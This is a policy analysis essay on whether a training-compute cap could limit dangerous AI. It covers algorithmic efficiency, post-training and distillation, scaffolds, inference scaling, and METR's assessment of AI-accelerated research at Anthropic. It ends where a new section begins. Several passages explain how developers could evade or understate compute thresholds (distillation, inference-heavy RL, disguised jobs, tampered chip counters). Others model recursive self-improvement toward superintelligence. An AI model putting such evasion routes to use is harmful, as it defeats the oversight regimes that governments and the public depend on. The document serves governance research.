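A newborn's brain also starts with structure and instincts that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the sum leaves out that search. A training run that had to repeat it would need far more compute. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of that concerns the brain, so what evolution passed on may be compact enough for researchers to replace with good design. Existing models can also pass on what they have learned to new ones.

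Language models learn less efficiently from text than people do. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for thirty years would encounter about 330 million words, while Llama 3.1-405B was trained on nearly 50,000 times as many tokens. This suggests a lot of room for improvement, although people also learn from sight, touch and trying things out, which the word count leaves out.

The comparison gives neither side a firm limit. The brain shows that some physical system reaches human ability with its amount of computation, whatever that is. It doesn't show that developers will find a way to do the same on chips, or how soon. Nor does it rule out methods that need less computation, since a dangerous system might need only some human abilities. Ajeya Cotra based a well-known forecast of advanced AI on such comparisons, with a median date of around 2050. Epoch AI recounts a later critique that this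 date may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated how fast software would improve. The modest conclusion for a cap is that no known principle keeps C_danger above 10^24 FLOP.

### A falling cap and small clusters

Barnett argues that as training becomes more efficient, governments will have to lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allows. He also concludes that governments may have to act well before any model could cause a disaster directly, because he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

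The second consequence is that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually train dangerous models, and lowering the cap would not prevent this. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. The table shows how many years of progress are needed before a cluster of a given size, running its chips at full speed, could train one within a year.

| H100s | FLOP in one year | At 3 times a year | At 6 times | At 60 times |
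|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 6.9 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 9.4 years | 5.8 years | 2.5 years |

At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, each date is a year later at the threefold rate and about seven months later at the sixfold rate. If training a dangerous model takes only 10^26 FLOP today, each date is about two years earlier at the threefold rate and about fifteen months earlier at the sixfold rate. The 60-fold column applies only if someone has already built a dangerous model that others can copy.

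MIRI's inspectors might miss clusters of 1,000 chips and would leave alone those of 16 or fewer. On the sixfold estimate, the clusters they might miss would become dangerous in about two years, and the ones they leave alone in about four. Inspectors could register smaller clusters, but Barnett notes that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive, and that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He thinks continued algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict research too.

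## What further training, tools and longer thinking add

A developer can get more from a fixed amount of compute by using better pretraining methods. It can also pretrain a model right up to the cap and then teach it to reason, connect it to software, give it longer to think or run many copies of it. Some of these steps use no training compute, and others use so little that a cap hardly limits them.

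### Models with equal pretraining loss

The clearest evidence comes from models that predict text equally well but differ in ability. Kaplan compared models' pretraining losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reported them, and Epoch AI's public ECI scores. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

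| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Claude gained 10.5 AECI points in eight months with no change in loss. At OpenAI, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points above it, both at almost the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, whose main advance was a larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

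Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons between the two companies' models are unreliable. Comparisons within a company are more reliable, though two models with equal loss may still differ in their pretraining. The reasoning models also thought for longer during the tests, so their scores combine the effects of training and extra inference.

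The gain is larger still over a longer period. OpenAI's ECI score rose from 125.8 to 152.0 between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the company's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that almost all of its progress over that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. However, OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the loss curve.

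### The compute-equivalent gain

Index points don't show how much training compute an improvement is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a unit for this. Suppose someone takes a model trained with C operations and improves it, for example by adding tools. If an ordinary model would need C′ operations to reach the same score, then

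compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests learning to use tools was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. It added about 0.1 per cent to the compute used to train Toolformer. If a 20-fold gain also applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that model would perform on such tests like one trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

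| Technique | Gain | Added training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13, answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10, several tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9, many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent with memory and copies of itself (LATS) | Over 10, programming | None | About 80 times |
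| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26, mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. They took their data from other people's papers, and many of the figures are lower bounds because they come from comparisons in which a small enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one. The gains are also specific to certain tasks. Training a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Multiplying the figures together can't predict what a present-day model would gain, because it is unclear how the techniques combine and developers already build many of them into their models.

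Epoch AI's more recent *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* covers the training that turned ordinary chatbots into reasoning models. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's older models, and uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests and two companies, the gains were equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. But the reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

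Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit the curve to, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and couldn't rule out that test questions had leaked into the training data. The three tests also consist of mathematics and science problems with clear answers, on which reasoning models do best. About a tenth of the benchmarks in its database showed practically no improvement, including one in which models must work out where a photograph was taken.

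### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to its high-scoring attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute for this training between making the attempts, learning from them and scoring them. Scoring takes little compute when a program only checks the final answer. It takes more when a second model judges each step, but those judgments give the first model more to learn from.

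A cap on "training" could miss most of this work, because generating attempts is inference. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learns from every attempt, generating them takes a quarter of the compute. If it learns from only one in ten, generating them takes 77 per cent. If a judge model of the same size also reads every attempt, generating and scoring them takes 87 per cent, and a developer who reported only the parameter updates would declare about an eighth of the total.

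Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, because the model trains on examples of good answers in the same way as it trained on text. A cap on all training compute covers this too, but Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, those shares are 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop a run of 10^24 FLOP but allow one of 10^22, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week.

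### Distillation

In distillation, a small model trains on a larger model's worked explanations. It learns faster from these than from ordinary text because it could not have produced them itself. Whether a cap covers distillation depends on how much earlier compute it counts, such as the compute used to train the larger model.

Suppose Llama 3.1-405B writes a trillion tokens and a developer trains a model with 37 billion active parameters on them. The training takes 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^12, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times as much. Training Llama itself took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap could count only the new model's 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 10^24 if it includes generating the synthetic data, as the EU does, or 3.9 × 10^25 if it also includes Llama's training, as Aguirre proposes.

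Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a version of its reasoning model R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. The usual figure for V3's training compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, leaves out the compute used to train that teacher. MIRI chose its cap partly by reference to this figure, so the cap may be less strict than it looks. A developer without a teacher might need more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to make an equally good model with the same methods, but developers can use today's models as teachers as long as those models remain available.

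Distillation is also hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews existing rules and finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer got round a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training split across several sites.

### Tools and scaffolds

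A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs the programs the model writes, returns the results, saves notes for later steps and lets the model try again after a failure. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so a training cap doesn't affect it.

The gain varies a lot from task to task. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, tools raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by just over 3 percentage points, to 17.7 per cent, on a test of expert knowledge in 100 fields. The difference was much greater on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and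 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A regulator who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated what the same model could do with a different setup.

Anyone with access to a model can write a better scaffold for it, including people who could never afford to train one. Davidson and colleagues warn that this lets many more people extend a model's abilities, possibly in ways its developer did not foresee. Better scaffolds can also make a model more capable after its release, without further training.

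### Longer thinking and many copies

A model that writes out its reasoning can break a problem into steps, check them and abandon approaches that fail. Reinforcement learning teaches it to do this well, and more inference compute lets it reason for longer. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to reasoning training and half to the extended thinking mode, which made answers 10 to 20 times as long. Even without that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training also came from longer answers. The share due to thinking was probably more than half.

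Sources disagree about how much training compute longer thinking can replace. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses an older rule that halving either training or inference compute and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need ten times as much inference compute to perform as well, whereas Ruiloba Portilla measured 25 times.

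Either way, the total compute needed depends on how many answers someone wants. Using a hundred times as much compute per answer matters to a company that serves millions of people, but makes little difference to a single user. A hundredfold longer answer from Llama 3.1-405B would take about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 performs in 80 seconds at full speed.

Running many copies helps in two ways. The simpler is to make repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

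1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 99.4 per cent. In practice the chance is lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for a plan that can be tried only once.

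Copies of a model can also divide a task, with one planning and the others carrying out parts of it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* described many such systems as little more than elaborate prompts and predicted that developers would start training models to cooperate. A cap would count that training but not the compute used to run the trained models together. Among the proposals for a cap, only Aguirre's speed limit directly restricts how many copies may work together.

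### Whether the gains level off

If post-training can improve a pretrained model only so far, a cap on pretraining would also limit what the finished model could do. One reason to expect such a limit is that reinforcement learning has no success to build on when every attempt at a problem fails. *CoScale-RL* (2026) also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning scales differently from pretraining and that developers can predict a run's final accuracy from the early part of its reward curve. A developer could therefore tell before a run ends that it will level off below a given accuracy.

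Pretraining also seems to affect how much a model gains from later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this with small models that learned a game from records of human play. The researchers used 11 pretraining budgets, from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, then fine-tuned the models to solve puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still performed better after fine-tuning at every budget. This fits Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness what pretraining provides, but the largest run used less than a millionth of a frontier model's compute.

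OpenAI's progress appears to have slowed somewhat. In Epoch AI's scores, o3 scored 4.5 points higher than o1 after four months, GPT-5 scored 3.2 higher than o3 after just under four more, and GPT-5.2 scored 2.0 higher than GPT-5 after another four. Pretraining loss stayed roughly level throughout. OpenAI then went back to improving its pretraining, starting with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz. However, the uncertainty around most of these scores spans four to eight points, which is more than the differences between them, and OpenAI may have been aiming for a cheaper model with GPT-5.

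Anthropic's recent models, however, make it unlikely that the company had already reached the limit of what post-training can add. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 in June 2026 and scored 169.9 on AECI. Two months later, Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher, at 174.6, with nearly the same loss, 0.248. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Neither pair proves that post-training produced the whole gain.

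Developers can also get past a stalled training run, and *CoScale-RL* describes one method. When a model can't solve a problem at all, the researchers collect more worked solutions to it and fine-tune the model on them. Once the model succeeds occasionally, they let it make more attempts until reinforcement learning makes the success reliable. The method needs a source of solutions, which could be people, a stronger model or a very long search.

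Each method probably levels off, and developers then find another. That would explain both the slowing between o1 and GPT-5.2 and the total rise of 26 points since GPT-4. It would also make a ceiling on capability a poor basis for a safety case, because a ceiling helps only if it lies below the level at which models become dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that the ceiling is not below that level.

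### What the cap should count

An agreement could count compute used for pretraining only, for all training, or for inference as well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the laws then being drafted were based largely on pretraining alone, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without reasoning training or long thinking would become dangerous at 10^28 FLOP of pretraining, and that the cap is 10^26. The cap appears to leave a 100-fold margin. If Epoch AI's tenfold gain is split equally between reasoning training and longer thinking, each multiplies the value of pretraining by about 3.2. Suppose also that unlimited reinforcement learning would raise the multiplier from reasoning training from 3.2 to 32, a figure that is purely an assumption.

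| What the cap counts | Pretraining | Gain from post-training | Gain from thinking | Equivalent pretraining | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10^26 | 32 | 3.2 | 10^28 | 1 |
| All training | 8.3 × 10^25 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.3 × 10^26 | 12 |
| All training, with long thinking banned | 8.3 × 10^25 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 38 |

A cap that counts only pretraining is the weakest choice, because a developer can put any amount of compute into later stages. Kaplan points out that a company could also move ordinary text prediction into its reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply. Such a cap would also encourage reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

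A cap on all training would limit, but not prevent, a shift of compute from pretraining to post-training. For such a cap, the middle row assumes that post-training adds 20 per cent to the pretraining compute. A developer who instead gave half the total to post-training would have 5 × 10^25 FLOP left for pretraining, 40 per cent less, and would benefit only if the extra post-training raised the gain from post-training by a factor of more than 1.7.

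Training is hard to tell from other work, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning look much like answers to customers, and a company could generate both on the same chips. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their jobs. H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and a dishonest owner could probably tamper with them. A workable rule would have to count the operations used for every attempt, every judgement by a scoring model and all synthetic data, and require the developer to show that the remaining operations served customers.

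If inference counted toward the same total as training, a popular model would become illegal just by being used, so a limit on inference would have to apply to each task or each system. In the example, banning long thinking triples the margin, which adds about eight months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The ban would also make current models much less useful, and inspectors could enforce it only on models that companies host themselves, because anyone with downloaded weights and a few chips could ignore it.

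The alternative to counting inference compute is to lower the training cap. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with precautions that begin well below the level of ability thought dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements. If enhancements could improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a government that considered 10^26 FLOP safe for an unenhanced model would set the cap at 10^25. The buffer has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, because people will be able to apply them to every model whose weights are already public.

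## Whether models under the cap could automate AI research

The size of the safety buffer needed depends on how fast people invent new techniques, and AI models now do part of that work. If models trained within the cap made AI research much faster, efficiency would grow faster each year while the cap stayed the same. For this reason, Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes a model whose only danger is that it could build a dangerous successor.

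### How the loop works

Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the most the cap allows. It runs thousands of copies to research better training methods. The copies propose changes to the network design, the data or the reinforcement learning, then write the code, run small experiments and analyze the results. If an experiment takes 10^22 FLOP, the company can run 10,000 of them with the compute of one full training run. It combines the changes that worked, tests the combination in a few larger runs, and trains a successor with another 10^26 FLOP. If the new methods are three times as efficient, the successor has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The successor is better at research than the old model, so the company uses it for the next round.

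No training run in this cycle exceeds the cap, and the cap doesn't limit how many copies of a model can run. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could run about 250,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, each writing 50 tokens a second. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but concludes that the loop could radically speed up progress.

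Better methods enlarge the workforce in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. They reduce the compute needed to run each copy, so a company can run more copies, and they let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. More copies alone may not help much, because research tasks depend on one another. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, however many copies the company ran.

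### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the most detailed outside study of how far this process has gone. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

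METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal when the speed-up began in late 2025.

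The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's capability index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

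METR relied on more than the index, but most of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, the information someone setting a cap would most want.

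Some of what has come out supports METR. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

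*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. A cap that only stopped training runs from growing faster would therefore not have prevented it. The internal models that Anthropic's staff rely on most may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so this doesn't prove that a model trained with less can double the pace of research. But even if they did take more, better methods would soon let developers train equally good models within the cap.

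The doubling also implies a more than twofold speedup in the improvement of methods, because capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, and training compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3.

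A 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up would drastically shorten the safety margin. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year, it would now grow between 16-fold (3^2.5) and 27-fold (3^3) a year, and a tenfold margin would last eight to ten months instead of two years. Starting from sixfold a year gives between 88-fold and 216-fold, which is hard to believe. The doubling may be an overestimate, or index points may not translate so directly into compute. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up would shorten the margin, though by much less.

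### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model graded the result.

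The grades come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude at least collaborated with a person on more than 90 per cent of the measured work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. The share of tasks that AI leads also can't be converted into a speed-up, because those tasks may be the quick ones, and the remaining tasks may determine how long the research takes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already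 leads.

### When the loop speeds itself up

Neither measurement shows that the loop can sustain itself. A better tool can double the pace of research once and leave it there. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether that can happen depends on a number that Davidson calls r and estimates as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

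Put differently, r is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. The loop then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, because each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With r = 2, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.4 to double efficiency again. Each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes less time. With r = 0.5, total research has to quadruple, so each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. With a workforce that has only doubled, that takes twice as long. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

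| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3.0 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 15 months | 2 years | 7.5 years |

A 16-fold gain, which is four doublings, would exceed a tenfold safety margin. If a government saw the first doubling take six months, it would have less than ten months before the other three were complete at r = 2. At r = 0.5 it would have seven years, during which it could lower the cap.

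Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Serious estimates of past efficiency gains include threefold, sixfold and tenfold a year. Growth rates here are logarithms of yearly factors, so if we assume for illustration that research effort has quadrupled each year, a threefold gain gives r = ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.8. A sixfold gain gives 1.3, and a tenfold gain gives 1.7.

### Experiments need chips

The simple condition assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice, someone with an idea also has to test it, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a combination of research compute K and labour L, human or artificial. The important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If both have equal weight, a standard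 form of the equation is

effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows but compute for experiments does not.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
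| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the research effort, so the loop would soon stop accelerating. At σ = 1, it could still accelerate, but r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, because doubling the labour would less than double the effort. *Efficiency vs Capability* warns that experiment compute might be a strong complement to labour, which corresponds to a low σ, but leaves this constraint out of its own model.

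Experience at Anthropic gives some evidence against a very low σ. Cotra assumes σ = 1 and works backwards from METR's result, calculating that labour would have to be four to nine times as productive to improve methods two to three times as fast. She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been made. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. At σ = 0.5, a twelvefold gain in labour would make research less than twice as fast, which is too little to explain METR's result.

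But METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. People may feel much faster at their desks while their experiments still wait for chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* addressed an earlier claim by Anthropic of a fourfold gain. It took this to mean that AI helped as much as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked, including meetings, and judged such a gain very unlikely. Thomas Kwa of METR was less sceptical. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. METR's finding also concerns training compute, so extra compute for experiments may explain some of the speed-up.

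Brinsa recounts one METR interview in which a researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because implementing an idea could take two days. With AI's help, they now test far more. For small tests, at least, labour had been scarcer than compute. That fits Barnett's finding that about half of the published innovations he studied needed little compute. Large tests still need a lot of compute. Better methods let a company reproduce last year's model with less, but checking whether a new method works at the cap still requires a training run at the cap.

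### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying chips at a fairly steady rate. Cotra points out that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the doubled pace going, AI therefore has to make researchers more productive each month than the month before.

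The value of r already reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If this happens quickly, r is low and the loop slows down. But r can change. A value estimated from the past decade may be too high for the next one, after AI has worked through the remaining easy ideas, or too low if better models find ideas that people would have missed.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR also reported no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR found evidence of ample room for further acceleration or just found no evidence of a limit. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within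 a year. A small fall in r would invalidate that extrapolation.

### Methods that need large runs

Some methods give their full benefit only in large training runs, and Davidson asks how much this weakens the loop. He imagines a mixture-of-experts design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If a company discovers it while its runs are small and then scales them up, the whole factor of 4 counts as algorithmic progress, although much of it came from the extra compute. Runs can't grow much in a software intelligence explosion, so an r estimated from past progress would be too high.

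Davidson thinks the estimate is only slightly too high, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months rather than over a decade, and training runs don't grow enormously in that time. In his invented example, the correction lowers the yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That is a reduction of about a quarter in logarithms, so an r of 2 would become 1.5 and the loop would still speed up.

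But an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and the loop would slow down. Rough estimates of r are close to 1, so even a modest correction could determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Davidson says nobody outside the companies knows the true size of the correction, and he wants them to publish the data needed to calculate it.

A cap on run size creates the conditions he describes, because new methods can't gain value from ever larger runs. This should lower r. But a cap at 10^26 FLOP still allows runs large enough to exploit most of what researchers have discovered so far.

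### A limit on one run and a limit on all the chips

Besides training its largest model, a company uses its chips to serve customers, run experiments and safety research, and operate the copies of the model that help with research. A cap on the size of training runs restricts only the largest jobs.

Cotra estimates that larger training runs now account for between a sixth and a quarter of Anthropic's progress, and better methods for the rest. A cap that stopped runs from growing would remove the contribution from larger runs, but progress would still be at least one and a half times as fast as before the speed-up.

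The cap might even free up compute for automated AI research. A company that had planned a training run of 10^27 FLOP could use the same chips for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for 100,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP. If research is limited mainly by the compute available for experiments, forbidding the large run would speed it up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to estimate what a limit on research compute would do. In this economic model, the pace of progress depends on how capable the company's AI already is and on the compute it gives to research:

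pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^ε

Gan sets ε at ½, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. He also assumes that a company's total compute doubles every six months. New chips would then double the pace each year even if the AI researchers didn't improve.

After two years under a cap on run size, the company would have 16 times as much research compute and would advance four times as fast at any given level of capability. If the rules had frozen its research compute instead, it would have gained nothing from new chips. Cutting research compute to a quarter of its current level would halve the pace immediately. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because Gan assumed both ε and the growth of compute.

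For slowing the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, limiting research compute is better than capping the size of training runs. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a limit on research compute restricts both the experiments and the number of AI copies proposing them, whereas a cap on run size restricts neither. The limit is harder to enforce because auditors have to distinguish research from other work, as they would under Larsen and Dean's ceiling.

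But freezing research compute would not necessarily stop the loop. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens on a fixed stock of chips. If r is high enough, better algorithms alone would keep reducing the compute each copy needs and making experiments more productive. The freeze would still slow the process by ruling out growth in compute, which would give governments more time to notice the algorithmic progress.

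Unused chips shorten the warning that members of an agreement get when someone breaks it, which is also a reason to limit the total number of chips and not only the share used for research. In Gan's model, a country six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had paused. After a two-year pause in which both kept buying chips, the same country would need less than six months.

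### Whether existing pretrained models would be enough

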